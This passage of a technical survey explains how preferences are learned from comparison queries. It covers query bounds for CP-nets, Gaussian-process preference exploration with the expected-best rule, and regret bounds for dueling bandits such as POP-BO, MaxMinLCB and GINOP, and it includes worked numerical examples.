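2. If all the answers agree, the feature has no parents.
3. If two answers differ, find a parent by binary search between those two settings.
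4. Divide the settings according to that parent's value. If answers still differ within a group, search there for another parent.

The total is at most n·U + e·⌈log2(n − 1)⌉ queries. Alanazi and colleagues call a network a tree if each feature has at most one parent. For a tree, U is 2, because the other features can all take their first value in one setting and their second value in the other. The teaching dimension is then exactly 2n.

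### Ten features with at most two parents

For n = 10 and k = 2, M = 8·4 + 3 = 35. The following six settings of the other nine features are enough, and six is the minimum.

| Setting | Values of the other nine features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| 5 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 |

The first row gives every pair of features the combination 0, 0. In the other five rows, each column has three ones in a different pattern. Any two columns share a one in some row, because they have six ones between them and only five rows to put them in. Since their patterns differ, each column also has a one where the other has a zero. Every pair of features therefore takes all four combinations.

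With U = 6, the teaching dimension is between 60 and 77, because there can be at most 17 arrows. The strategy takes 60 questions about the settings and at most 17 × 4 = 68 for the binary searches, so at most 128 in total. There are 5,120 possible swaps.

| Parents allowed | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Queries that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | at least 19 | 20 | 56 |
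| 2 | at least 35 | 60 to 77 | 128 |
| Any number | 1,023 | 5,120 | 5,120 |

If the number of parents is unlimited, the learner may have to query every swap. With a fixed limit, the number of queries grows only as n log n. Even so, 128 comparisons is about three times as many as volunteers in the heart transplant study answered. The number needed for a tree is closer to what one person might tolerate.

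Learning without equivalence queries takes more questions when most features are irrelevant. Koriche and Zanuttini's method tests a feature only after a counterexample involves it, while a learner with only membership queries has to test every feature to find out whether it matters.

The counts double if tables may have gaps, as they would for someone who considers a patient's dependents only if the patient is young. A "no" to "do you prefer A to B?" could then mean that the person prefers B or has no preference, so the learner must also ask whether they prefer B to A. Letting people answer "neither" would avoid the second question.

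All of these bounds, including the lower bounds based on the teaching dimension, apply to swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature. Alanazi and colleagues leave open whether comparing outcomes that differ in several features could reduce the number of queries.

### Wrong answers

A single mistake can lead the binary search to the wrong parent. If the person in the dinner example had mistakenly chosen white in query 3, the search would have continued with the dessert and the place, and returned the dessert as the parent of wine.

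Alanazi and colleagues analysed learning from a person who always gives the same wrong answer to certain questions, so repeating them doesn't help. With n features, each entry in the table for a feature with k parents applies to 2^(n−1−k) swaps. If the person gets all of those wrong, the learner cannot recover the entry. With ten features and two parents, that takes 128 wrong answers among the 5,120 swaps. If the number of parents is unlimited, one wrong answer can be enough to make an entry unrecoverable.

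Exact learning is still possible if the errors are spread out. The learner replaces each question with n − 1 variants, each changing one other feature, and takes the majority answer. At most k of the variants can have a different correct answer, because only a change to a parent matters. With ten features and two parents, the learner can tolerate one wrong answer among the nine variants, or four if the person says "I don't know" instead of answering wrongly, according to Alanazi and colleagues' theorem. Guarding against wrong answers raises the total from 128 queries to as many as 1,152.

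Random errors are harder for this method to handle. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 2% of the majorities for a feature with two parents will still be wrong. Over a hundred or more such questions, the learner would probably make at least one mistake. That error rate is realistic, since the volunteers who compared kidney patients departed from their own usual answers at least that often on contested pairs.

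Swaps may also increase the error rate. Two dinners that differ only in a feature the person hardly cares about are nearly tied, so the answers will be erratic. The learner treats a changed answer as evidence of a parent, so it may build a large table for a feature that barely matters. In practice, it seems better to aim for a network that fits most of the answers than for an exact one. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* proposes an algorithm that allows for incoherent answers when it searches for parents, and tests it on synthetic and real data.

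### Do real preferences have few parents?

There is little evidence on how many attributes matter to real people or how many parents each attribute has. Koriche and Zanuttini expect only a small fraction of a product's attributes to matter to a buyer, but they do not measure how many. Boutilier and colleagues describe a network for displaying a medical record with six components, such as X-rays and a doctor's notes. No component has more than two parents, but the network is an illustration and was not learned from a doctor's choices.

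A CP-net may need few parents per attribute even when a person's weights interact a good deal, because an arrow is needed from one attribute to another only if changing the first reverses or removes the preference over the second. Having few arrows makes the network easier to learn, but it does not show that an additive utility would fit.

If the limit on the number of parents is too low, the learner can miss a dependence completely. Suppose a person prefers red wine except when the first, fifth and ninth of the other features all have the value 1. None of the six settings above has that combination, so the person answers "red" six times, and a learner that assumes at most two parents concludes that wine has no parents. A few random swaps at the end might reveal the exception, but it applies to only one setting in eight.

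The requirement that networks be acyclic is also disputed. Koriche and Zanuttini report an objection by Goldsmith and others that it excludes some simple human preferences. For example, a person may want their jacket and trousers to contrast, and like black with white as much as white with black. The preferred jacket then depends on the trousers and vice versa, so the arrows form a loop. In 2004, before that objection appeared, Boutilier and colleagues reported that acyclic networks worked well in their own projects on web pages and medical displays, and that they found it hard to think of reasonable cyclic ones in other areas. They also suggested merging the features in a loop into one. The jacket and trousers would become a single feature with four values, though this would require larger tables.

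## Gaussian-process utilities over measured outcomes

A CP-net is easy to learn only if few features affect each preference. A learner can make the much weaker assumption that similar outcomes have similar utilities, which allows utility to follow any curve and features to interact in any way.

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to experiments that return several measurements. Its pilot studies involved data scientists and engineers at Meta who tune the policies that rank recommendations. Each candidate design z needs a slow experiment, which produces an outcome x = f(z), here a list of four to nine measurements. The team wants the design with the highest utility u(f(z)) but knows neither f nor u. It learns about f from experiments and about u from pairwise comparisons of outcomes.

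The learner alternates between batches of experiments and sessions of comparisons. The comparisons can use hypothetical outcomes, so the person doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish. An older approach skips the comparisons and maps every design that can't improve on one measurement without getting worse on another. Lin and colleagues object that this wastes experiments on trade-offs the person would never choose. Another approach models utility directly as a function of the design, but each new comparison has to wait for slow experiments.

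### How one answer changes the whole function

A Gaussian process treats the utilities of any finite set of outcomes as jointly Gaussian. The kernel supplies their covariances. With a common choice, the correlation between u(x) and u(x′) is

exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the lengthscale. Two outcomes two thirds of a lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.8, and at three lengthscales it is about 0.01. Lin and colleagues give each measurement its own lengthscale. They assume Thurstone–Mosteller noise, so the person chooses A over B with probability

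Φ((u(A) − u(B))/(√2·λ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose every utility starts with mean 0 and variance 1. Outcomes A and B are far apart, while C is close enough to A that their utilities have a correlation of 0.8. The person chooses A over B, and answers are noise-free. Before the answer, the gap u(A) − u(B) had mean 0 and standard deviation √2. The answer shows that the gap is positive, which raises its mean to 1.13. The expected utilities become 0.56 for A, −0.56 for B and 0.45 for C, although the question did not involve C. If answers are noisy, with λ = 1, the same choice is weaker evidence, and the three means are 0.40, −0.40 and 0.32.

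After someone chooses between two options, the exact distribution over their utilities is no longer Gaussian, so Lin and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable utilities given all the answers and fits a Gaussian around them.

### Finding the best outcome or learning the utility

If the learner had to stop now, it would recommend the outcome with the highest expected utility. A natural way to score a query is therefore by how good the recommendation will be, on average, once the answer is in. Computing this directly is slow, because the learner has to find a new best outcome for every pair and every possible answer. Lin and colleagues proved that, with noise-free answers, it can instead choose the pair with the highest value of

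E[max(u(A), u(B))],

the expected utility of the better option. The argument has two steps:

1. After the answer, the learner can always recommend the winner. Its recommendation is therefore worth at least E[max(u(A), u(B))] on average.
2. Take any other pair, and suppose the learner would recommend A* after one answer and B* after the other. The better of A* and B* is never worse than whichever one it would recommend. The pair (A*, B*) therefore has an expected best option worth at least as much as the recommendation that the original pair would lead to.

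For a Gaussian process the score has a simple formula. Let Δ be the expected utility of A minus that of B, and let σ be the standard deviation of the utility gap. Then

E[max(u(A), u(B))] = E[u(B)] + Δ·Φ(Δ/σ) + σ·Φ′(Δ/σ),

where Φ′ is the normal density. Two outcomes with expected utility 7 and σ = 1 score 7.40. Replacing one of them with an outcome whose expected utility is only 5, but with σ = 4, raises the score to 7.79. The rule will thus try a doubtful option if it might turn out to be excellent.

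Information gain serves a different aim, which is to learn as much as possible about u itself. If h(p) is the entropy in bits of an answer with probability p, the gain is

h(average of P(A over B)) − average of h(P(A over B)),

with both averages taken over the utilities that the learner still considers plausible. The second term discounts answers that are unpredictable only because of noise. A pair scores highly when each plausible utility predicts the answer confidently but they disagree with each other, hence the rule's other name, Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It takes no account of whether the outcomes are any good.

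### A case with three candidate utilities

Suppose the learner has narrowed a person's utility down to three candidates over four outcomes.

| Candidate | Probability | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | u(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

The learner would recommend A, with an expected utility of 7.25, if it asked no more questions. If answers are noise-free, only two pairs would be informative, because the candidate utility functions all rank the other pairs the same way.

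| Pair | Expected best option | Information gain | Utility of the recommendation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 8.25 | 0.81 bits | 8.25 |
| C or D | 4 | 1 bit | 7.75 |

The expected-best rule selects the comparison between A and B. The answer determines which outcome to recommend, although candidates 1 and 2 may both remain. Information gain selects C and D because the two answers are equally likely. If the person prefers D, candidates 2 and 3 remain, and the learner recommends B even though A may be better. However, identifying the utility exactly takes an average of 1.5 questions if the first compares C and D, and 1.75 if it compares A and B.

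Bradley–Terry noise lowers the information gain to 0.49 bits for A and B and 0.87 bits for C and D, but it doesn't change either choice.

### What the expected-best rule guarantees

When answers are noisy, the expected-best rule may not choose the best query, but Lin and colleagues proved that its recommendation is worth at most about 0.43λ less than the best query would achieve with noise-free answers. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, proved a similar bound of 0.28, on the usual scale, for Bradley–Terry noise. In the example, asking about A and B therefore leads to a recommendation worth at least 7.97, which is still better than asking about C and D. The guarantee is of little use when the noise is large compared with the utilities at stake.

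This guarantee covers only the next question. Astudillo and colleagues also studied the expected shortfall after many questions, in the setting where people compare options directly, with no experimental stage. The shortfall is the utility of the best option minus that of the option the learner would recommend. Under the expected-best rule, its expected value after n questions is o(1/n), so it shrinks faster than 1/n.

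The proof tracks the learner's uncertainty about how the person ranks the options. Each answer reduces this uncertainty, on average, by at least a constant times the probability that the current recommendation is wrong. The uncertainty is finite to begin with, so those probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds. The expected shortfall never rises as answers come in, and a sequence that never rises and has a finite sum must shrink faster than 1/n. (The published proof leaves out the point about never rising, which its last step needs.)

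The constants in the proof are large. With ten options, answers that are right at least 90% of the time, and a largest utility gap ten times the smallest, the proof guarantees only that the recommendation is wrong in at most about 1,850 rounds on average.

The theorem also assumes a finite list of options and queries about pairs. Either all utility gaps must lie between two positive limits, or every answer must have the same chance of being right, however close the options are. A Gaussian-process prior meets the first condition only if small gaps are excluded, so for these models the theorem covers only the constant error rate. It does not cover a Gaussian process with Bradley–Terry or Thurstone–Mosteller noise, which both groups use. Regret bounds for kernel models address continuous sets of outcomes.

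Even under these conditions, some plausible rules don't converge. Expected improvement, a standard rule when a learner can measure utility directly, scores a pair by how far its better member is likely to exceed the best current estimate. Astudillo and colleagues constructed a case with one option known to be worth 0 and two whose values are uncertain. With probability 0.3, say, those two are worth 1 and 0.5 in an unknown order, and otherwise they are worth −0.5 and −1. Expected improvement compares the two uncertain options forever. The learner finds out which is better but never whether either beats the known option, so the expected shortfall stays at 0.3. The expected-best rule instead compares an uncertain option with the known one.

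Their simulations showed the same weakness. They used six problems with four to seven inputs, began with random queries, and then let each rule choose 150 more. Expected improvement did well early and then tended to stall. With two options per query, the expected-best rule did best on every problem except the car cab design. Offering four options at a time reduced the shortfall faster.

### The 2022 experiments

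Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated people. The main experiments used four problems.

| Problem | Inputs to the design | Measurements | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety | 5 | 3 | a product of three increasing curves |
| DTLZ2 (synthetic) | 8 | 4 | minus the distance from a target |
| OSY (synthetic) | 6 | 8 | a sum of bent lines |
| Car cab design | 7 | 9 | a sum of bent lines |

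The bent lines represent either diminishing returns or a sharp drop in utility once a measurement crosses a limit. The simulated people chose the worse option 10% of the time, which was roughly the error rate in the Meta pilots. Participants in those pilots took 8 to 13 seconds per comparison on average, so Lin and colleagues allowed 75 comparisons, which would take about 15 minutes.

The learner needs information about which outcomes are possible before it can choose useful questions. A box covering the full range of each measurement also contains combinations that no design can produce, such as the best value of every measurement at once. The expected-best rule favors these combinations and wastes queries on them. For each query, Lin and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new random function from the learner's current model of the experiments and searching only the outcomes that function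 can produce.

In the first test, the learner ran 16 or 32 initial experiments and then only asked questions. Over 100 repetitions, two versions of the expected-best rule did at least as well as every alternative on all the problems. The version of information gain that searched the same plausible outcomes did slightly worse. The expected-best rule also did worse when it searched the whole box.

The second test spread the 75 comparisons over three rounds, each followed by a batch of 8 or 16 new experiments. The expected-best rule consistently found better designs than every other method except a benchmark that knew the true utility. It beat random experiments, a method that mapped trade-offs without asking anyone, and a method that modelled utility directly from the design. Asking all 75 questions in one session after the initial experiments worked about as well as three sessions of 25, which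 matters if repeated interruptions are a burden. All these results come from simulations, and no theorem shows how many questions the full procedure needs.

### A utility that never falls

In *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025) add the assumption that raising a measurement never lowers utility, which Gaussian processes can't easily include. They replace the Gaussian process with eight small neural networks. An exponential function keeps all the connection weights positive, so a network's output can't fall when an input rises. Training penalises a network unless it rates the chosen outcome higher than the rejected one by some margin. The eight networks start from different random weights, and the differences between their predictions represent the learner's uncertainty.

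Wang and colleagues also ask only about outcomes that an experiment has already produced, because people may be disappointed to learn that an outcome they liked doesn't exist. Their version of the expected-best rule treats the utilities of the two outcomes as independent. This ignores information, but it generally worked better than the original when answers were noisy.

The study tested the ensemble and the Gaussian process on six problems, with 20 repetitions each. The learner began with 10 or 20 comparisons, then alternated between one experiment and one comparison. The ensemble found better designs than the Gaussian process on every problem, and a linear model did slightly better than the ensemble only where the true utility was linear. Allowing questions about hypothetical outcomes improved the Gaussian process's results, but they remained worse than the ensemble's. Without the monotonicity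 constraint, the ensemble did worse but still beat the Gaussian process, so the constraint explains only part of its advantage.

The ensemble also predicted choices more accurately after the initial comparisons, at 92% on average compared with 86%. Wang and colleagues also say its uncertainty estimates are much better, but their evidence is weak because they score a model by the average probability it assigns to the correct answer, which rewards overconfidence. A model that is right 92% of the time scores 0.92 if it assigns a probability of 1 to every prediction, but only 0.85 if it assigns 0.92. The ensemble's score was within 0.01 of its accuracy on all six problems, which is about what it would get by always assigning a probability of 1.

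Training the ensemble took about four to six seconds on a laptop processor, and the Gaussian process took less than half a second. The more serious problem is misspecification. Lin and colleagues give two examples: a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, and a drug whose concentration in the blood should be close to a target. An increasing utility can't represent either preference unless someone first replaces the measurement with its distance from the target.

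Both sets of experiments provide little evidence about interactions between measurements. Seven of the eight utilities that Lin and colleagues tried, counting those in their supplement, rank outcomes the same way as some additive utility, and so do five of the six in the later study. These utilities are either sums or products, and the products become sums after taking logarithms. The exception in the 2022 work is a utility that drops almost to zero when any of six constraints is broken. The expected-best rule beat its competitors by a wide margin on this utility. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because comparing two nearly worthless outcomes does little to help find the best one.

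### Clinicians' trade-offs between treatments

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) studies a utility in which the weight of each symptom can depend on the patient. Its example is Parkinson's disease, for which levodopa and dopamine agonists are two standard first treatments. A query shows a clinician two possible outcomes for a patient of a given age, sex and disease duration. Each outcome is a set of 13 scores from 0 to 4 for symptoms such as tremor, poor sleep and impaired cognition. The Gaussian process takes both the scores and the patient's characteristics as inputs, so it can learn interactions between them.

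The simulated clinician gave one point of tremor about as much weight as four points of impaired cognition for patients under 50, and reversed the ratio for patients over 80. The weights of complications such as involuntary movements depended on sex. For any one patient, the utility was linear in the scores, much as it was for the interviewees in the kidney study who counted dependents only for some patients.

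The aim is to estimate a treatment effect, which Giordani and colleagues define as the probability that, among patients with the same characteristics, a clinician would prefer the outcome under agonists to the outcome under levodopa. If this probability exceeds one half, agonists are the better choice. Neither of the earlier rules is designed for estimating it. Estimating it doesn't require finding the best possible outcome, and it may not depend on every part of the utility.

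Their small example has two outcome scores, mobility and pain relief. Half of the comparisons between treated and untreated patients show a gain of one point in both. The other half show a gain of one point in mobility and a loss of one point in pain relief. Suppose the learner knows nothing about either weight, not even its sign. The effects on pain relief cancel, so whether to treat depends only on the weight of mobility. A question about pain relief alone gives no information about the treatment effect, but its ordinary information gain is still positive because the answer reduces uncertainty about the utility.

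Giordani and colleagues choose the query with the highest information gain about the treatment effect. To make this fast, they approximate the effect by a weighted average of utility gaps, giving the most weight to pairs whose ranking is least certain under the model. They proved a bound on the average error of this approximation, which the learner can compute in every round. If the variance of the gaps equals λ², the bound is 0.12. At ten times that variance, the bound exceeds 1, which is useless for a probability, so the guarantee is meaningful only once the relevant gaps are known fairly precisely. They did not prove how many queries the rule needs.

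In the experiments, the learner started with 20 random comparisons and chose the rest from about 1.37 million pairs of real patients' outcomes. Giordani and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients from the same data, so that they knew each patient's outcome under both treatments. They also created versions in which agonists reduced tremor but impaired cognition, more so in older patients and after more years. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effect, multiplied by 1,000, for a mild version of this trade-off. Prediction-based information gain is a rule designed to predict how the clinician would judge each treated–untreated pair separately.

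| Rule | 40 comparisons | 80 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.4 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Information gain about the utility | 13.2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Prediction-based information gain | 11.7 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Information gain about the treatment effect | 6.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

After 80 comparisons, the targeted rule's typical error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 9 for ordinary information gain and 10 for random questions. Its loss from recommending the wrong treatment was about a quarter as large as that of ordinary information gain, and when the trade-off was twice as strong, its squared error at 80 comparisons was a fourteenth as large. When the two treatments led to nearly identical outcomes, the three active rules tied, and all beat random questions. By 150 comparisons, the targeted rule had little advantage over the prediction-based one.

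After 80 or more comparisons, the three active rules' accuracies in predicting the clinician's answers to new comparisons differed by no more than about two percentage points, but their errors in the treatment effect differed severalfold. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a learned utility is good enough for a particular decision.

The simulation was easier than a real study in several ways. The estimated and true effects used the same distributions of patient outcomes, so the only errors came from estimating the clinician's preferences. In a real study, the treatments' effects would also be uncertain. The single simulated clinician followed the assumed noise model exactly and, at the chosen noise level, correctly judged a one-point difference on a single symptom more than 99% of the time. The data scientists at Meta made errors in about 10% of their comparisons,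 and different clinicians would also disagree with each other.

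## Bounds for kernel and general utility classes

The convergence theorem of Astudillo and colleagues does not cover smooth utilities with Bradley–Terry noise, but other researchers have proved regret bounds for that case.

### When both options count

Suppose a music service plays a listener two songs and asks which was better. Both songs take up the listener's time, so both count towards regret. Researchers call this problem dueling bandits. If the best song has utility u* and the service plays A and B, the regret of that round is

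u* − (u(A) + u(B))/2,

and R_T is the total over T rounds. With u* = 5, u(A) = 4 and u(B) = 2, the round's regret is 2. A variant called weak regret counts only the better song and would be 1 here. It is never larger, so a bound on the first kind covers both.

A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T, so a bound is useful only if it grows more slowly. Suppose R_T is at most C√T. The average regret per round is then at most C/√T, which falls below ε after C²/ε² queries. With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, that takes 10,000 queries. If the service then recommends a song drawn at random from all its plays, the expected loss equals the average regret. A regret bound therefore also limits the number of queries needed to find a good outcome. In the bounds below, C can grow slowly with T.

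### Kernel utilities and two constants

The kernel class contains utilities that are sums of kernels centred on various outcomes, u(x) = a1·k(x, x1) + a2·k(x, x2) + …, together with the limits of such sums. Each has a norm, whose square is the sum of ai·aj·k(xi, xj) over all i and j, and the learner knows an upper limit B on it. If k(x, x) = 1 for every outcome, then

|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ B·√(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

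Two outcomes with a kernel value of 0.8 can therefore differ in utility by at most 0.63B. The utility here is a fixed, unknown function, unlike in the Gaussian-process model, and the bounds hold for every function in the class. Each of these utilities is also a weighted sum of features, but there may be infinitely many features, in which case a bound that grows with the number of weights is useless.

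The maximum information gain γ_T takes the place of the number of weights. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) used it to bound regret for learners that see noisy scores. For comparisons, list T pairs and let K be the table of covariances between their utility gaps, as the kernel would give them. Then

γ_T = the largest possible value of ½·ln det(I + K/λ),

where λ is a positive constant and the maximum is over all choices of T pairs. This is the most that T noisy measurements of utility gaps could reveal. Suppose that λ and the variance of each gap are both 1. A hundred measurements of the same gap give ½·ln 101 ≈ 2.3, while a hundred unrelated gaps give 100 × ½·ln 2 ≈ 35. If outcomes resemble each other, later measurements mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed, and γ_T grows slowly.

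For a linear utility with d features, γ_T grows like d·log T. For the smooth kernel used in the last section, it grows like (log T)^(d+1), where d is the number of measurements that describe an outcome. For Matérn kernels, a common family that allows rougher functions, it grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), where ν is the kernel's smoothness parameter.

The second constant, κ, measures how flat the Bradley–Terry curve can become. At a utility gap of g, one divided by the slope of the curve is

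e^g + 2 + e^(−g),

and κ is the largest value this takes for any pair. At a tie it is 4. With utilities in [−5, 5], the gap can reach 10 and κ exceeds 22,000. Raising the gap from 10 to 11 moves the probability of choosing the better option only from 99.995% to 99.998%. The bound of Zhu and colleagues for recovering weights worsens with wide gaps for the same reason.

### From T^(3/4) to √T

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the first regret bound of this kind for comparisons over a continuous set of outcomes in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. Their method, POP-BO, keeps every utility in the class that makes the past answers almost as probable as the best-fitting one does. It then compares the previous round's new outcome with the outcome that could beat it by the most under any remaining utility. Reusing an outcome can save effort. For example, when office occupants compare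 temperatures, they remember the last setting and have to try only one new one.

The regret bound for POP-BO is of order (γ_T·T)^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. The exponent is 3/4 because, in the proof, the allowance for "almost as probable" has to grow like √T. Even if γ_T were constant, the bound on average regret would shrink only like T^(−1/4), so halving it would take 16 times as many queries.

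Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024) improved the dependence on T by treating the choice of a pair as a game. For every pair, their MaxMinLCB method computes a lower confidence bound on the probability that the first option wins. It finds each option's lowest bound against any other option, picks the option for which this value is highest, and compares it with the opponent that gave that value. Suppose A's lower bounds are 0.45 against B and 0.60 against C, B's are 0.30 against A and 0.50 against C, and C's are both at most 0.10. A has the highest minimum, 0.45 against B, so the method compares A with B. The regret is of order γ_T·κ²·√T. With κ = 22,000, κ² is about 480 million. If γ_T grows faster than √T, the bound grows faster than T and gives no useful guarantee.

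Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, removed κ from the main term and reduced γ_T to its square root. For the same class of utilities and Bradley–Terry noise, their method works in rounds of increasing length:

1. Start with every outcome as a candidate.
2. In each query of the round, compare the two candidates whose utility gap is most uncertain.
3. At the end of the round, fit a utility to that round's answers alone.
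4. Remove any candidate that some other candidate almost certainly beats, and start a longer round.

With 10,000 queries in total, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625 queries, and a final one has the remaining 112.

Uncertainty in step 2 depends on which pairs the learner has asked about, not on the answers, so the learner could choose all of a round's pairs before the round begins. This allows narrower confidence intervals, which saves a factor of √γ_T. The constant κ disappears from the main term because the surviving candidates have similar utilities, so comparisons between them fall on the steep part of the curve. In the proof, κ drops to 6 after the first round, which requires the survivors' utilities to differ by at most about 1.3.

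The resulting regret is of order √(γ_T·T), but only when T exceeds a constant T₀. The full κ still applies in the first round, which has only √T queries. If removing the poor candidates took even κ queries, T would have to be at least κ², or about 480 million when utilities span [−5, 5]. The theorem removes κ from the long-run rate, but it does not show that a learner can ignore κ in a short session.

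For an error of ε in the probability that the best outcome beats the recommended one, Kayal and colleagues need on the order of d/ε² queries for a linear utility over d features and 1/ε^(2+d/ν) for a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, again ignoring logarithms. With ν = 2.5 and ε = 0.1, the second formula gives about 4,000 queries for four features and a million for ten, so assuming only that the utility is smooth does little to limit the number of queries when outcomes have many features.

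They compared the method with MaxMinLCB on artificial functions and on a task built from Yelp reviews. The Yelp task had 275 restaurants, each described by 32 numbers that a language model computed from its reviews. It used the star ratings of 20 users as their true utilities. The new method had lower regret on every test. Its regret stayed high during each round and fell sharply at the end, when the method dropped the poor candidates, so a real user would see many bad restaurants early on.

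The logarithms in such bounds can matter more than the powers of T. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) proves a regret bound for tuning a walking aid from its wearer's comparisons, which contains the factor √(T·(log T)^(d+1)). If the device had four settings (d = 4), this factor alone would be about 4,000 after 1,000 comparisons, or 4 units of regret per round. It would fall below 0.1 per round only after about 280 million comparisons. The bound describes how regret grows in the long run, so it can't be used to decide how long a fitting session should last.

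### Neural networks

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma et al., 2025) replaces the kernel with a neural network that predicts utilities. The learner picks one option first and then a rival for it. One version picks by an upper confidence bound and the other by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible utility at random and acts as if it were true. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives the regret as order κ·d̃·√T, where the effective dimension d̃ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the network's features vary appreciably.

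The theory applies to very wide networks, whose internal features barely change during training, so they behave almost like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. The bound therefore does not account for what a smaller network gains by learning new features. Its main term also still contains κ.

### The eluder dimension

Bounds for arbitrary classes of utility functions need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on a kernel. One such measure is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of outcomes in which no outcome's utility is determined by the utilities of the earlier ones.

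Suppose the learner knows that one of 100 flats is worth 1 to the tenant and the others are worth 0, but not which one. If it finds that the first flat is worth 0, the second may still be worth 0 or 1. The same holds for each flat up to the 99th, but the first 99 values determine the last, so the eluder dimension is 99. If the utility is instead w1·(quiet) + w2·(closeness), the learner can work out every flat's utility from the utilities of two flats, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the eluder dimension is 2 if the measurements are exact.

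The general definition allows for small errors. An outcome is ε-independent of earlier ones if two utilities in the class can differ by more than ε on it even though their squared differences on the earlier outcomes sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every outcome is ε′-independent of those before it, for a single ε′ ≥ ε. For linear utilities with d features, it grows like d·log(1/ε).

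The example of the 100 flats also shows why the VC dimension doesn't work here. No utility in that class gives two flats a value of 1, so the VC dimension is only 1. Predicting the utility of a random flat is easy, because a guess of 0 is right 99% of the time, but finding the good flat can require looking at nearly all of them. For comparisons, researchers apply the same definition to pairs and their utility gaps.

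### Deciding whether to ask at all

Most regret bounds assume a query in every round. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) let the learner present a pair without asking about it, and bound both the regret and the number of queries. In each round, the learner faces a situation, such as a new listener, and chooses two of A available actions. The preference function can come from any known class, provided that preferences are transitive and gaps lie between −1 and 1. With Bradley–Terry answers, that range keeps κ close to 5.

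The AURORA algorithm keeps a version space of functions that stay close to its past predictions. In each round it finds the best action under each function. If this is the same action for all of them, AURORA plays it twice and asks nothing. Otherwise it asks for a comparison of two actions drawn from these candidates, uniformly at first. Once the estimated regret reaches a limit of order √T, it draws worse-looking actions less often.

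Let Δ be the smallest utility gap between the best action and any other in any situation, and let D be the eluder dimension at tolerance Δ. Ignoring logarithms and a factor β for the size of the class, the bounds are

- regret: the smaller of √(A·T) and A²·D/Δ;
- queries: the smaller of T and A³·D²/Δ².

When functions in the version space have different best actions, two of them must differ by at least Δ on some pair of candidates. The eluder dimension limits how often that can happen, so for a fixed Δ the number of queries grows only logarithmically with T. But the constants are large. With A = 10, D = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the second query bound is 2.5 million, so it guarantees fewer queries than rounds only if the service runs for more than 2.5 million rounds.

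Near-ties again make it hard to limit the number of questions, although a wrong choice between nearly tied actions adds little regret. Sekhari and colleagues extend their bounds to problems where only some situations have near-ties. They also prove that any learner that guarantees regret of order √(A·T) on every problem must ask questions in a constant fraction of rounds on some problems.

### GINOP: choosing both options together

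Ben Yahmed and colleagues aimed for a bound that covers general utility classes and has no κ in its main term. They assume that utilities lie between −S and S, that the true utility function belongs to a known class, and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their method is called GINOP, for "generic informative optimism".

After each answer, GINOP finds the utility û that makes all past answers most probable. Its confidence set contains every utility whose log-loss (minus the log-probability of those answers) is within a margin of û's. The set has the same form as the one in POP-BO, but the margin hardly grows with the number of answers and depends mainly on log N, where N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class to within 1/T.

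Let ω(A, B) be the largest disagreement between any two utilities in the set about the gap u(A) − u(B). GINOP presents the pair with the highest

û(A) + û(B) + ω(A, B).

Suppose three utilities remain for four songs.

| Utility | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit û | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between A and C could be 1, −1 or 2, so ω(A, C) = 3 and the pair scores 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. Playing A twice scores 6, because the gap is always zero. A and B score 5.5, because their gap is the same under all three utilities. The gap varies most for C and D, where ω is 4, but D is probably a poor song and the pair scores 6. GINOP therefore plays A and C, because both might be good and comparing them is informative.

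The regret of a round is never more than ω for the chosen pair, as long as the true utility is in the confidence set. The proof takes three steps:

1. The true lead of the best outcome x* over A exceeds the lead according to û by at most ω(x*, A).
2. GINOP chose (A, B) over (x*, B), so the lead of x* over A according to û is at most ω(A, B) − ω(x*, B).
3. The same two steps apply to B. When the four inequalities are added together, the terms containing x* cancel, and twice the regret is at most 2ω(A, B).

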